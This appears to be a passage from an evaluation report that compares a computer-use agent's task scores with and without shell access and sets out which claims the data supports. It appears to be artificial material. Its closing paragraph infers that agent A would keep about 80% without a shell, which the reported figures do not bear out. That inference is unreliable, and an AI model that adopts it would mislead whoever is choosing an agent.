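| Tasks | 361 tasks; a person completed each one by clicking on the restricted machine |
| Harness | Same model, prompt and screenshot tool in both conditions; 100 steps; one run per task and condition |
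| Open action space | Mouse, keyboard and shell |
| GUI-only action space | Mouse and keyboard; no terminal, macro editor or developer tools on the machine; formulas allowed |
| Open score | 288 of 361 (79.8%) |
| GUI-only score | 257 of 361 (71.2%) |
| Difference | 8.6 points (95% interval 4.9 to 12.3) |
| Routes in the open condition | Scripts on 162 tasks (45%), clicking on 199 (55%), classified by what made the checked change |
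| Tasks that B scripted | 159 of 162 passed with scripts; 128 of the same 162 passed by clicking |
| Supported claim | In this harness, B completes about 80% of tasks like these with a shell and about 71% without one |

The report does not support claims about how B would perform on software unlike that used in the tasks, or about whether B's scripts damage parts of a file that the checkers ignore. The evaluator would need variation tests to assess performance on other software, and stricter checks to detect the damage.

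Agent A clicked through every task in the open condition, where it tied with B, so it should score about 80% without a shell too. Based on this second score, the company with the booking system would choose A.
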